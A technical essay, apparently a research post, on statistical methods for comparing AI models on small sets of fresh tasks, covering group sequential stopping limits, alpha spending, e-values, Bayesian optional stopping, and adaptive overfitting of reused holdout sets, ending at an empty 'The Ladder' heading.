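*Optimal scheduling of interim analyses in group sequential trials* (He, Cro and Billot, 2025) sets out the theory behind this calculation. The values of $Z_k$ are jointly normal, with correlation $\sqrt{n_j/n_k}$ between an earlier look $j$ and a later look $k$. With five equal batches, the correlation is 0.45 between the first and last looks and 0.89 between the last two. A computer can therefore use the joint distribution to calculate the false positive rate for any set of limits.

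One equation can't determine five limits, so each method adds a rule for how the limits change from look to look. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes the two classic rules. Pocock's limits, from 1977, are the same at every look, $u_k = c$. O'Brien and Fleming's, from 1979, start high and fall as data accumulate, $u_k = c/\sqrt{t_k}$. For both rules, a computer searches for the $c$ that makes the total false positive rate 5%. With five looks, $c$ is 2.413 for Pocock and 2.04 for O'Brien-Fleming.

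Suppose the evaluator plans 500 tasks in five batches of 100, and the paired difference has a variance of 0.16 per task, as with two similar models that both score near 80%. The standard error of the lead is 4 points after the first batch and 1.8 points after the last.

| Tasks so far | Information fraction | O'Brien-Fleming limit | Gap required by O'Brien-Fleming | Gap required by Pocock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
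| 100 | 0.2 | 4.56 | 18.2 points | 9.7 points |
| 200 | 0.4 | 3.23 | 9.1 points | 6.8 points |
| 300 | 0.6 | 2.63 | 6.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 400 | 0.8 | 2.28 | 4.6 points | 4.8 points |
| 500 | 1.0 | 2.04 | 3.7 points | 4.3 points |

A single test after all 500 tasks requires a gap of 3.5 points, which means a lead of at least 18 tasks. The O'Brien-Fleming rule is simple to apply because every gap in its column corresponds to about 18.2 tasks, so the evaluator stops at the first planned look where one model has solved at least 19 more tasks than the other. Pocock's limits require a lead of 10 tasks at the first look and 22 at the last.

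| True lead | Design | Power | Average number of tasks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Single test | 80% | 500 |
| 5 points | O'Brien-Fleming | 79% | 400 |
| 5 points | Pocock | 70% | 350 |
| 10 points | Single test | almost 100% | 500 |
| 10 points | O'Brien-Fleming | almost 100% | 240 |
| 10 points | Pocock | almost 100% | 160 |

O'Brien-Fleming limits therefore save a fifth of the tasks when the true lead is 5 points, with almost no loss of power. To keep 80% power for that lead, the maximum has to rise from 502 tasks to about 516 with O'Brien-Fleming limits, or about 617 with Pocock's. Pocock himself recommends against using his own limits, according to slides from SISCER, a University of Washington summer course. About 61% of published group sequential trials use O'Brien-Fleming limits, according to *From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs*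 (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

Ham, Jasin and Zhao (2026), in *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, computed the stopping limits that minimise the average sample size for a chosen effect and power. These limits typically made early stopping easier by allowing much of the error at the early looks, and the average sample was 5–10% smaller than with Pocock's limits and 25–35% smaller than with O'Brien-Fleming's. Such limits are attractive if each task is expensive and more are always available. If the supply of fresh tasks is capped, O'Brien-Fleming's limits are safer because they keep more power for the final look.

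An evaluator without special software can use Peto's rule, which *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* describes alongside the other two. The rule requires a p-value below 0.1% at each interim look and below 5% at the end. With four interim looks, the false positive rate can't exceed 5.4%, the sum of the five thresholds.

### Looks at unplanned times

Organisers postpone contests, and batches vary in size. Lan and DeMets solved this problem in 1983 with alpha spending, which treats the 5% false positive rate (alpha) as a budget. Before the test, the evaluator chooses a function $\alpha^*(t)$ that gives the share of the budget available by information fraction $t$. The course notes *Early Stopping* give a version that approximates O'Brien-Fleming. For a total of 5%, it is

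$$\alpha^*(t) = 4\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{2.24}{\sqrt t}\right)\right]$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$.

The formula comes from imagining an evaluator who watches the lead continuously and stops if it reaches a fixed number of tasks. If the two models are equally good, a lead that reaches this number is as likely to be above it later as below it. The chance of having reached it by time $t$ is therefore twice the chance of being above it at $t$. Either model could take the lead, which doubles the chance again and gives the factor of 4. The value 2.24 makes the total chance 5% at $t=1$.

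This function allows a cumulative false positive risk of only 0.0001% by the first of five equally spaced looks, 0.08% by the second, 0.8% by the third, 2.4% by the fourth and 5% by the fifth. The version that approximates Pocock's limits, $0.05\ln[1+(e-1)t]$, allows 1.5% by the first look.

To find the actual limits, the computer sets $u_1$ so that the chance of a false positive at the first look is $\alpha^*(t_1)$. It then finds the second limit from

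$$\Pr(|Z_1|<u_1 \text{ and } |Z_2|\ge u_2) = \alpha^*(t_2)-\alpha^*(t_1)$$

and continues in the same way. The calculation at each look needs only the dates and sizes of the looks so far.

Suppose delays leave the evaluator with only two looks, after 250 and 500 tasks. The O'Brien-Fleming function allows a 0.3% risk at the first look, which gives a limit of 2.96 and a required gap of 7.5 points. At the second, the limit is 1.97 and the required gap is 3.5 points, almost the same as without an interim look.

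The evaluator still has to fix the maximum number of tasks beforehand, because $t$ is a fraction of it. The timing of checks also can't depend on the results, since adding a check because one model is just short of the limit would raise the false-positive rate again.

### Stopping for futility

An evaluator may also want to stop when a significant result has become unlikely. Suppose the new model in the 500-task design leads by only three tasks, or 1 percentage point, after the first 300. To reach significance, it must lead by 19 tasks at the end. The chance of that is about 17% if its true lead is 5 points and about 1% if its true lead is the observed 1 point.

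Because the true lead is unknown, some trials average this chance over the leads that the data support. This average is called the predictive probability of success, and it is about 3% in this example if all leads were equally plausible beforehand. *Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions* (2025) proposes stopping when this probability falls below a threshold chosen in advance.

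Futility stops can't raise the false positive rate, since they only remove opportunities to declare a winner. They reduce power, because some comparisons that look hopeless would have recovered. Some designs use the reduction in false positives to lower the limits for declaring a winner. The futility rule is then binding, and ignoring it raises the false positive rate above 5%. With a non-binding rule, the evaluator leaves those limits unchanged and may continue past a futility stop.

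Whether a trial continues can depend on the limits chosen. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalyses a cancer trial under several designs. The hazard ratio compares how fast the disease progresses in two groups, and a value below 1 favours the new treatment. With an O'Brien-Fleming design for 702 patients, the ratio at the second look was 0.87, just below the futility limit of 0.88, so the trial would have continued. With a Pocock design for 838 patients, the ratio was 0.88, above the limit of 0.85, so the trial would have stopped.

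Like any non-significant result, a stop for futility does not rule out a real lead. In the 500-task example, an ordinary 95% interval for the lead after 300 tasks runs from −3.5 to 5.5 points.

### Why early winners look too good

If a test stops early because a model has a large lead, that lead is probably inflated by luck. With Pocock's limits, a test can stop at the first look only if the observed gap is at least 9.7 points. If the true lead is 5 points, this happens 12% of the time, and the average observed gap in those cases is 11.6 points. With O'Brien-Fleming limits, a test almost never stops at the first look, but 7% of tests stop at the second, with an average observed gap of 10.4 points.

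Asikanius, Wolbers and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features*, distinguish this conditional bias from the average bias over all trials, including those that run to the end. The average bias is usually small. They also cite work by Freidlin and Korn, who found that early stopping typically doesn't exaggerate effects much more than selecting the significant results of ordinary trials does. The figures here are consistent with that finding. In a separate 100-task test with no interim looks, significant gaps in favour of the better model would average 10.2 points.

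Trialists have several ways to adjust the estimate, which Asikanius and colleagues illustrate with a fictional cancer trial that stops at its first look:

| Method | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.61 | 0.44–0.84 |
| Median-unbiased estimate | 0.61 | 0.44–0.84 |
| Adjustment for average bias | 0.62 | 0.44–0.84 |
| Adjustment for bias given the early stop | 0.78 | 0.45–0.98 |
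| Repeated confidence interval | – | 0.41–0.92 |

The median-unbiased method ranks all possible outcomes, counting an earlier stop as stronger evidence, and gives an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. Adjusting for the early stop itself changes the estimate much more, but the result is less stable and can even make a successful treatment look harmful. Asikanius and colleagues report no consensus on a preferred method, and most trials publish unadjusted results.

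The repeated confidence interval is the easiest to calculate. The evaluator replaces 1.96 in the ordinary formula with the limit for that look. If a model leads by 10 points at the second O'Brien-Fleming look, the ordinary interval is 4.5 to 15.5 points and the repeated interval is 0.9 to 19.1.

AI evaluators can often do better by announcing the winner early but still running all 500 tasks and publishing the final gap. If they always do this, the estimate has no bias from early stopping. A drug trial may have to stop for ethical reasons once the drug is found to be effective, but nobody is harmed if two models attempt the remaining tasks.

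### Robot policies under a fixed maximum of trials

Robot researchers are also short of data, because someone has to reset the scene after each trial. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a test called STEP for comparing two policies, the programs that control a robot. The researcher sets a maximum number of trials and may check the results after each one. STEP divides the allowed false positive rate equally among these checks and calculates exact limits for pass-or-fail results instead of relying on a bell curve.

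In simulations, applying an ordinary fixed-size test after every trial produced too many false positives, while STEP kept the rate below 5%. The team also applied STEP to completed experiments to find out when it would have stopped:

| Task | Success rates | Maximum trials per policy | Trials per policy before STEP decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Folding a towel | 56% and 92% | 500 | 23 |
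| Cleaning up a spill | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Placing a carrot on a plate | 59% and 68% | 100 | no decision |
| Stacking cubes (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

Planning for 500 towel trials instead of 50 delayed the decision by only four trials, which is useful for an evaluator who doesn't know how large the lead will be. But under any stopping rule, a small difference still takes many trials to resolve. For the carrot comparison, Snyder and colleagues estimate that resolving the difference between 59% and 68% requires a maximum of about 500 trials. The two-sample formula for a fixed-size test gives a similar answer, about 445 per policy.

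The guarantees assume that trials are independent draws from the same conditions. But the 50 towel trials used five starting positions, ten times each, so the 19-trial result is stronger evidence about those positions than about folding towels in general. Snyder and colleagues also compared STEP with a method valid at any stopping time, which needs no maximum number of trials but had less power when the policies performed similarly.

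Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied Pocock's limits to existing results from AI models that process images and text. For pairs of models whose scores were more than 2 points apart, the method usually saved at least 60% of the examples. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed all of them. The team reports that its method separated 76% of pairs, against 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. The comparison is unequal because the sequential method could use up to 14,400 examples.

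An evaluator can also stop testing once an interval is narrow enough, whichever model leads. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that does this. In nine experiments with about 200 questions and ten planned attempts at each, the software cut 57–97% of the attempts and changed scores by an average of 0.6 points. Most of the attempts it cut were repeats, so the savings provide little evidence about how many separate tasks an evaluator needs. In a simulation, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. The software stops less readily when a model's success rate is below 1%, because an interval near zero can become narrow before the first rare success appears.

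### Where fresh tasks differ from patients

The statistical methods used in clinical trials assume that later patients resemble earlier ones, but contest batches can differ in ways that a paired comparison doesn't cancel. For example, one model may lead on a batch with a lot of geometry and trail on the next. Suppose two models are equally good on average, but the true lead varies between batches with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error after the first batch is then 5 points instead of 4, and the false positive rate at Pocock's first look rises from 1.6% to 5.4%.

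Randomising the order of tasks prevents this within an existing test, and Pilditch's method requires it, but an evaluator can't shuffle tasks that don't exist yet. If the batches differ noticeably, it is better to include the variation between them in the standard error, although five batches give only a rough estimate of that variation.

Unlike a drug in a trial, a model can also change during testing. A developer may update the model behind a public name, and results from before and after the update then describe different models. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) guards against this by checking the model's identifier after every call and aborting if it has changed. Five monthly batches also take long enough for a new version to replace the one under test.

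After a contest ends, people post its solutions online, so a later version of a model may have been trained on them, and an agent with web access can look them up. Both models should therefore attempt each batch as soon as it appears. If an updated model replaces one of them partway through the comparison, the evaluator should start again with new tasks.

A set of 30 tasks is hardly large enough for an interim look. After 15 tasks, the O'Brien-Fleming spending function sets the p-value limit for stopping at 0.3%. To meet it in an exact sign test, one model would need to win all of at least ten disagreements, a lead of at least 67 percentage points. Pocock's p-value limit for two looks is 2.9%, so the evaluator could stop after a 7-0 split. But a 6-0 split at the end would no longer be enough, although it would be without the interim look.

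Small medical trials check results partway through when they compare one group of patients with a fixed reference rate. *Likelihood-Ratio E-Value Monitoring for Benchmark-Based Decisions in Early-Phase Oncology Trials* (2026) gives limits for 10 to 40 patients. One set allows a trial to declare success after 5 responses in 10 patients, 11 in 30 or 14 in 40, and to stop for futility after no responses in 10 patients or only 6 in 30. An evaluator could use similar limits to test whether a model exceeds a fixed success rate, since chance then affects only the model's score.

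### Preregistered stopping plans

No public evaluation of a frontier model appears to have preregistered a plan for when to check interim results and when to stop. Several evaluations from 2026 preregistered other parts of their design. For example, the physics study locked its prompts, predictions and pass criteria before testing Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it fixed the number of trials at five per model for each set of physical laws.

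*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage caused by AI agents, preregistered that the held-out models would run last and that the team would read those models' results once, after all runs had finished. It labelled its tests of two Claude models exploratory and left them out of its main conclusions. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) committed to an analysis in March 2026, before the models it would test existed. The test on the first eligible release, Grok 4.20, was confirmatory, and the tests on the five later models were exploratory.

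These studies had less need for a stopping plan because they fixed the number of trials and read the results once, so repeated looks could not inflate the false-positive rate. A stopping plan matters more for public rankings that add a contest or a monthly set of tasks and publish the standings each time. Anyone who followed MathArena's contest results in 2025 and waited for one model to pull ahead was taking repeated looks without correcting for them.

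## Checking results at any time

People who follow a public ranking can't easily use group sequential limits, because nobody has fixed the number of contests in advance. E-values avoid this problem. An evaluator can calculate an e-value after every task, stop at any point, or add tasks because the results look promising, and the chance of ever declaring a false difference stays at or below 5%. But the evaluator needs stronger evidence. Among tasks that only one of the two models solves, a model has to win eight in a row, where an ordinary one-sided test requires five.

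### Betting against equality

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes an e-value as a bettor's winnings in a game that is fair if the null hypothesis is true. Formally, an e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis.

If models A and B are equally good, each task that only one of them solves is a coin toss. Suppose a bettor starts with a stake of 1 and bets as if A wins 75% of these tosses. At fair odds, each win for A multiplies the stake by $0.75/0.5 = 1.5$, and each win for B multiplies it by $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$. If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain. After $b$ wins for A and $c$ for B, the e-value is

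$$E = 1.5^{\,b} \times 0.5^{\,c}$$

A large $E$ is evidence against equality. Ville's inequality, from 1939, gives the threshold. Under the null hypothesis,

$$\Pr(E \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any time}) \le \alpha$$

For a 5% false positive rate, the threshold is 20. Suppose bettors start with a stake of 1 in a fair game and quit on reaching 20. Their average final wealth can't exceed 1, but it would if more than one in 20 of them reached 20.

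| Tasks only B solves | Tasks only A must solve (one-sided exact test, one look) | Tasks only A must solve (e-value, any number of looks) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 | 12 | 15 |

If the evaluator applies the exact test after each of the first 20 tosses, its false positive rate rises from at most 5% to 9.9%. The e-value's false positive rate over the same 20 tosses is 2.1%, and it stays below 5% however long the test continues.

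These figures are for an evaluator who decided beforehand to look only for a lead by A. To look for a lead by either model, the evaluator can split the stake between a bet on A and a bet on B. Either model then needs ten straight wins, compared with six in the two-sided exact test.

The evaluator also has to choose how much to bet, which depends on a guess at A's win rate. If the guess is 75% and A does win 75% of the tosses, the e-value takes 23 to 26 tosses on average to reach 20. If A wins less than about 63%, the e-value tends to shrink, even if A is the better model with a win rate of 60%. A wrong guess reduces power but never raises the false positive rate. An evaluator with no good guess can spread the bet evenly over all win rates from 0% to 100%. The e-value then reaches 20 when either model leads 8-0, 11-1 or 14-2.

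*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that a bet of this kind is equivalent to Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s with its lower limit for accepting the null hypothesis removed.

An evaluator can multiply the e-values from successive contests. A 4-0 split gives an e-value of $1.5^4 = 5.1$, which is weak evidence. If the evaluator includes the next contest because of this result, and it also ends 4-0, the product is 25.6, which passes the threshold.

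The guarantee assumes that each toss is fair given all the earlier results. If A is better at one contest's problems and B at the next contest's, early wins within a contest predict later ones, so the tosses are not fair even if the models are equal overall. The safe alternative is to bet once per contest, on A's average lead. Without further assumptions, a 10-point lead then multiplies the stake by at most 1.1, so the stake would need at least 32 such contests to grow 20-fold.

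### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence applies the same idea to intervals. The evaluator runs a separate bet against every possible success rate and keeps the rates whose bets have not reached 20. With 95% probability, this procedure never excludes the true rate, so the evaluator can stop at any time and report the current interval.

If each bet spreads its stake evenly over all other rates, the interval for a model that solves 24 of 30 tasks runs from 53% to 96%, compared with 63% to 90% for the ordinary Wilson interval. For 80 of 100 tasks, it runs from 65% to 91%, compared with 71% to 87%. In both cases the interval is at least 50% wider, and the extra width has no benefit for an evaluator who always planned to stop at 30 or 100 tasks.

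### A simulated trial with 20 looks

In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) measured this disadvantage in a simulated drug trial. In the control group, 30% of patients respond. In the treatment group, either 30% or 45% respond. The trial has up to 200 patients per group, with results checked after every ten. The intended false positive rate is 2.5%, so the e-value has to reach 40. Each figure comes from 50,000 simulated trials.

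| Stopping rule | False positives | Power | Average patients per group if the drug works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary p-value at every look | 14.8% | 93.3% | 74 |
| Posterior probability above 97.5% | 13.5% | 93.2% | 76 |
| O'Brien-Fleming | 2.5% | 86.1% | 140 |
| E-value | 1.2% | 72.3% | 139 |
| Posterior probability, stricter threshold | 2.0% | 68.8% | 134 |

The first two rules have high power only because they make it so easy to declare success. Among the others, O'Brien-Fleming detects the effect most often. The e-value needs about as many patients as O'Brien-Fleming but misses twice as many real effects. The Bayesian rule controls false positives only after Sokolova and Sokolov raise its threshold from 97.5% to about 99.8%, a value they found by simulation.

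The e-value's power depends heavily on the bet. The 72% comes from the best bet for the true effect, a win rate of about 66% among pairs in which exactly one patient responds. A bet on 75% lowers the power to 59%, and a bet on 55% lowers it to 12%. Power also falls when the effect is smaller. If the drug raises the response rate by 10 points instead of 15, the e-value detects the effect 29% of the time and O'Brien-Fleming detects it 53% of the time.

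Sokolova and Sokolov also report that the ranking reverses when the trial checks results after every pair of patients. The e-value's power rises to 75%, while O'Brien-Fleming's falls to 10% with 4.3% false positives. That drop is almost certainly an artefact. If both of the first two treated patients respond and neither control patient does, the estimated standard error is zero and the test statistic is infinite, so it exceeds any limit. This happens in $0.3^2 \times 0.7^2 = 4.4\%$ of trials without an effect and $0.45^2 \times 0.7^2 = 9.9\%$ of trials with one, which nearly matches the reported figures. In theory, O'Brien-Fleming limits keep about 86% power here even under continuous checking. The case for e-values is therefore that they don't need a maximum sample size, rather than that they have higher power.

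### Methods for stopping AI evaluations early

Several teams published methods in 2026 for evaluating AI models with fewer questions. Most assume a large bank of existing questions and save money by asking or grading only some of them. But with fresh tasks, the main expense is writing them.

Arviv and colleagues use Pocock's limits rather than e-values. Their software can stop when one model has a significant lead, when a score is precise enough, when two models are equivalent within a margin, when a model is clearly above or below a threshold, or when more data would add little precision. On a bank of 14,400 questions with images, stopping at a margin of ±2.5 points saved 80% of the cost, and stopping at ±1.5 points saved about half. They say that users may stop for any reason without losing the guarantees. That holds at the planned looks, since the limits cover all of them at once, but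 not at looks added later. Because they estimate performance on a wider population of questions, the interval is still 2.7 points wide after all 14,400. An interval for the fixed bank would have shrunk to zero. The method doesn't rely on predictions, so it would work for fresh tasks and unusual models, but in these experiments the first look came after 600 examples.

*CELEUS* (2026) uses e-values to build a confidence sequence. A small AI model predicts how the model under test will score on each question. The software then grades mostly the questions where the prediction is likely to be wrong, and weights the results to remove the resulting selection bias. To reach an interval 5 points wide, the method needed 3,242 graded answers from a bank of 115,700 knowledge questions, 60% fewer than a plain e-value method needed. On two other banks, the reductions were 54% and 62%.

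An ordinary interval from a random sample of fixed size needs at most about 1,540 questions for the same precision, so the savings from *CELEUS* offset only part of the extra grading needed to be able to stop at any time. *CELEUS* also saves only grading, because the model under test first has to answer every question in the bank. Using it therefore makes sense if human experts grade the answers, but not if a program does.

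*CELEUS* gives separate guarantees for the fixed bank and for the population behind it. To get from one to the other, it widens the interval on each side by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.025)}{2N}}$$

where $N$ is the size of the bank. For 115,700 questions this is 0.4 points, but for 100 it is 15 points and for 30 it is 27 points. Banks with fewer than about 3,500 questions can't reach the 5-point width at all. The small model's predictions need no earlier results on the questions, so it can make them for fresh tasks too. If the model under test is very different from it, the predictions will be poor and the savings smaller, but the interval remains valid.

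Other methods predict a new model's answers from older models' results on the same questions. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) needed as few as one-fifth as many questions as random sampling to get an equally narrow interval, using data on more than 4,400 models and 21,500 questions. The method estimates a model's score on the fixed question bank, and the evaluator must choose the number of questions in advance. Its coverage is only approximate. When they tried a standard inequality that gives an exact guarantee, the margin after 1,200 questions was ±157 percentage points.

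*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) turns this approach into a confidence sequence, so the evaluator can stop at any time. The interval remains valid even if the predictions are bad, because the evaluator makes each one before seeing the answer. Bad predictions only make it narrow more slowly. In simulations, the interval narrowed more slowly for models unlike their predecessors. Choosing questions at random was often about as good as the more elaborate strategies. Neither method offers much for fresh tasks, which have no record of older models' answers. An evaluator could create one by running many older models on the new tasks, but with only 30 tasks it is easier to run the new model on all of them.

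Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, instead ask whether one model's lead on a fixed set of questions would persist over more attempts. Their method, BB-EDGE, runs every model on the whole set repeatedly and updates an e-value for each pair of models after each full run, with a correction for the number of pairs. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, it separated 41 of 45 pairs after two runs, with 67% fewer runs than the next best method. Gao and colleagues also show that methods which treat questions as a random stream can wrongly identify a leader when each model is better at different questions. This could happen, for instance, if the early questions suit one of the models. They state that their results apply only to the fixed questions, not to unseen ones, so for a contest of 30 problems, BB-EDGE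 could establish which model is better on those problems but not which is better at mathematics.

### The dispute over Bayesian stopping

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released *optstop*, Pilditch's stopping software, in August 2026. It tracks a credible interval for each question and each group of questions, and stops when an interval is narrow enough or is no longer shrinking. The savings of 57% to 97% mentioned earlier, on tests of about 200 questions, come from full runs in which Pilditch recorded where the software would have stopped. For pass-or-fail scores, the savings were 59% to 84%. For continuous scores, the software would have stopped after 54 to 142 of 2,000 attempts, before it had tried every question.

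The target was a 97% credible interval 5 points wide. For a model that scores 83%, an interval that narrow requires roughly 1,000 questions, not 200, to describe the wider population. Pilditch expects smaller savings from leaner designs. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, which announced the software, suggests trying it first on finished evaluations, then alongside a full run, before letting it end a run.

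Pilditch justifies stopping at any time with the stopping rule principle. A Bayesian posterior depends only on the prior and the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data given each possible true value. The reason for stopping doesn't affect either.

Suppose A wins nine tosses against B and loses three. The one-sided p-value is 7.3% if the evaluator planned to stop after 12 tosses, but 3.3% if the plan was to stop at B's third win, even though the tasks and answers are identical. For a true win rate $\theta$, the likelihood is proportional to $\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$ under both plans, so the posterior is the same. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) lists as a criterion for any good measure of evidence that it should depend on what happened, not on what might have happened under the plan. People have always disagreed about this principle. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*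 (2018) quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who thought it patently wrong when he first heard it in 1952 and later could hardly believe that anyone resisted it.

Frequentists object that a Bayesian evaluator can stop at a favourable moment. Suppose the evaluator considers every win rate equally likely beforehand and declares model A better once the posterior probability that A is better exceeds 95%. Four wins in the first four tasks are enough, since they raise the probability to 96.9%. If the models are equally good, this happens one time in 16, and an evaluator with unlimited tasks is certain to declare A better eventually. In Sokolova and Sokolov's trial, the corresponding rule gave 13.5% false positives instead of 2.5%.

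Bayesians reply that they want to know how often a conclusion is right among all the cases that end with the same posterior, which the false positive rate doesn't measure. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, repeat a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder that supports this view. It generates 20,000 experiments with no effect and 20,000 with an effect drawn from the prior, and stops each one when the odds reach 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with odds of, say, 10 to 1 for an effect, about ten had an effect for every one that didn't. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) adds that a researcher who reports such odds can't mislead readers by hiding the stopping rule.

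The reply works only if the prior is right. De Heide and Grünwald show that the odds can lose this meaning when researchers use a convenient default prior and the true effect is a fixed value instead of a draw from that prior. They conclude that only someone whose prior expresses their actual beliefs can fully ignore the stopping rule. For example, the evaluator who considers every win rate equally likely gives no extra weight to the models being about equal, even though close contests between leading models are common. The win rate that the bettor assumes in an e-value resembles a prior, but *Safe Testing* (2019) calls it a hope rather than a belief. If it is wrong, the evaluator loses power but keeps the error guarantee.

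A Bayesian also can't ignore every stopping rule. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) points out that some rules carry information beyond the test data. If a developer ends a public test because private tests went badly, the decision to stop is itself evidence about the model.

These objections partly apply to *optstop*. Its prior for each question depends on the data, and the stopping rule principle doesn't cover such priors. The low coverage in Pilditch's simulation came from small samples, not early stopping, so the intervals can be too narrow even when nobody stops early. A rule that ends testing once the interval is narrow enough also stops sooner after a lucky start. With a uniform prior and a target width of 20 points, an evaluator would stop after 16 straight successes, but would need about 60 tasks if the model solved 80% of them.

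The two camps can agree when the null hypothesis is a single exact value, such as a fair coin. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves that, with such a null hypothesis, requiring a Bayes factor of at least $1/\alpha$ keeps the false positive rate below $\alpha$, whatever rule the researcher uses to stop. The bet spread evenly over all win rates is such a Bayes factor. After four straight wins it is only 3.2, even though the posterior probability that A is better is already 96.9%. An evaluator who compares two models on the same tasks and waits for a Bayes factor of 20 therefore satisfies both camps. If the models attempt different tasks, their common success rate is unknown under the null hypothesis, and most Bayes factors no longer guarantee this limit on false positives.

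### With fewer than 100 tasks

If all the tasks already exist, the evaluator should run both models on all of them and use an ordinary test. Suppose the better model alone solves 24% of tasks and the weaker one alone solves 4%, a true lead of 20 points. On 30 tasks, the one-sided exact test detects the lead 56% of the time, and the 75% bet described above detects it about 24% of the time. On 100 tasks, both detect it more than 95% of the time. If the lead is 10 points, with the better model alone solving 15% of tasks and the weaker one alone solving 5%, the exact test has about 70% power on 100 tasks and the bet has roughly 50%.

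If tasks arrive in batches up to a known maximum, tests with O'Brien-Fleming limits lose almost no power. An e-value is worth the lost power when nobody knows how many tasks there will be, or when someone may extend the test because of its results. E-values therefore suit monthly public contests, provided each model's advantage is reasonably stable from one contest to the next.

For a claim that a model can't do something, the option to stop at any time can require no extra tasks. To test whether a model solves fewer than 10% of tasks, the evaluator can bet that it never succeeds, so that each failure multiplies the e-value by $1/0.9$. The e-value passes 20 after 29 straight failures, the same number of tasks that a fixed test requires. But a single success reduces the e-value to zero for good, so an evaluator who expects a few successes should make smaller bets.

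Methods that choose questions from a large bank offer almost no benefit for a test set this small. *optstop* and BB-EDGE can still save money by reducing repeated attempts when each attempt is expensive, as with AI agents that work for hours. The evaluator should run every task once before repeating any, since skipping new tasks loses more information than skipping repeats.

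## Using the same held-out tasks more than once

A test becomes a little less held out each time a developer sees a model's score on it, changes the model and tests again. The tasks stay secret, but the developer uses the scores to choose which changes to keep, so the model gradually comes to fit those particular tasks. Someone who sees only total scores can raise a model's score on 30 tasks from 80% to 100% in about 45 rounds without making the model any better.

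Researchers call this adaptive overfitting. It doesn't require contamination, since the model never trains on the tasks. It can inflate a score more than picking the best of several undisclosed variants does, because each round builds on chance gains from earlier ones.

### Climbing without getting better

For example, a model with a true success rate of 80% might solve 24 of 30 held-out tasks. Its developer then makes a small change, perhaps to the model's instructions, that affects the results on three random tasks, each of which the model still has an 80% chance of solving. The developer keeps the change if the number of solved tasks rises and undoes it otherwise.

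Every version would still solve 80% of new tasks. But the developer keeps only the changes that happen to fix a failure, so the score on these 30 tasks can only rise. On average, it reaches 27 after about 11 attempted changes and a perfect 30 after about 45. If the developer instead tried 45 unrelated versions with the same true rate, the chance of any perfect score would be only 5%.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a similar attack on yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits random answer sheets, keeps those that got at least half the answers right, and combines them by majority vote. With 30 questions, a kept sheet has a 56% chance of being right on any one question. Of 100 sheets, the attacker keeps about 57, and the majority vote gets about 83% of the 30 questions right, although the attacker would still be guessing on new questions.

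With $k$ submissions and $n$ questions, the inflation from such an attack grows roughly as $\sqrt{k/n}$. Feldman and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst-case inflation is smaller when each question has more possible answers. Random answer sheets would therefore achieve little on AIME, where each question has 1,000 possible answers. The developer in the first example could still raise their AIME score, because their method starts from a model that can already solve most of the tasks.

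### The reusable holdout

One defence is to tell developers less about the results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares each model version's average score on the training data with its average score on a secret set. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as one percentage point, the algorithm returns the training score, and the developer learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more, it returns the secret score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget $B$. When the budget runs out, it stops returning scores.

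Thresholdout also adds noise to the threshold, so that no single secret task has much influence on any answer. A developer therefore can't learn enough about any one task to fit the model to it. The same idea underlies differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing individuals.

The training score is only a first guess, and any other guess would work. An evaluator of language models could instead use the score on an older public test and keep the fresh tasks as the secret set.

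Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability $1-\beta$, all answers to $m$ questions are within $\tau$ of the truth until the budget runs out, provided the secret set is large enough. With the constants from their proof, a sufficient size is

$$n \ge \frac{1536\,B\,\ln(4m/\beta)}{\tau^2}$$

For large budgets, a second version of the bound grows only as about $\sqrt{B}$. In both versions, the number of questions appears only inside a logarithm, so a large secret set can be used to answer an enormous number of questions, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

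### The Ladder

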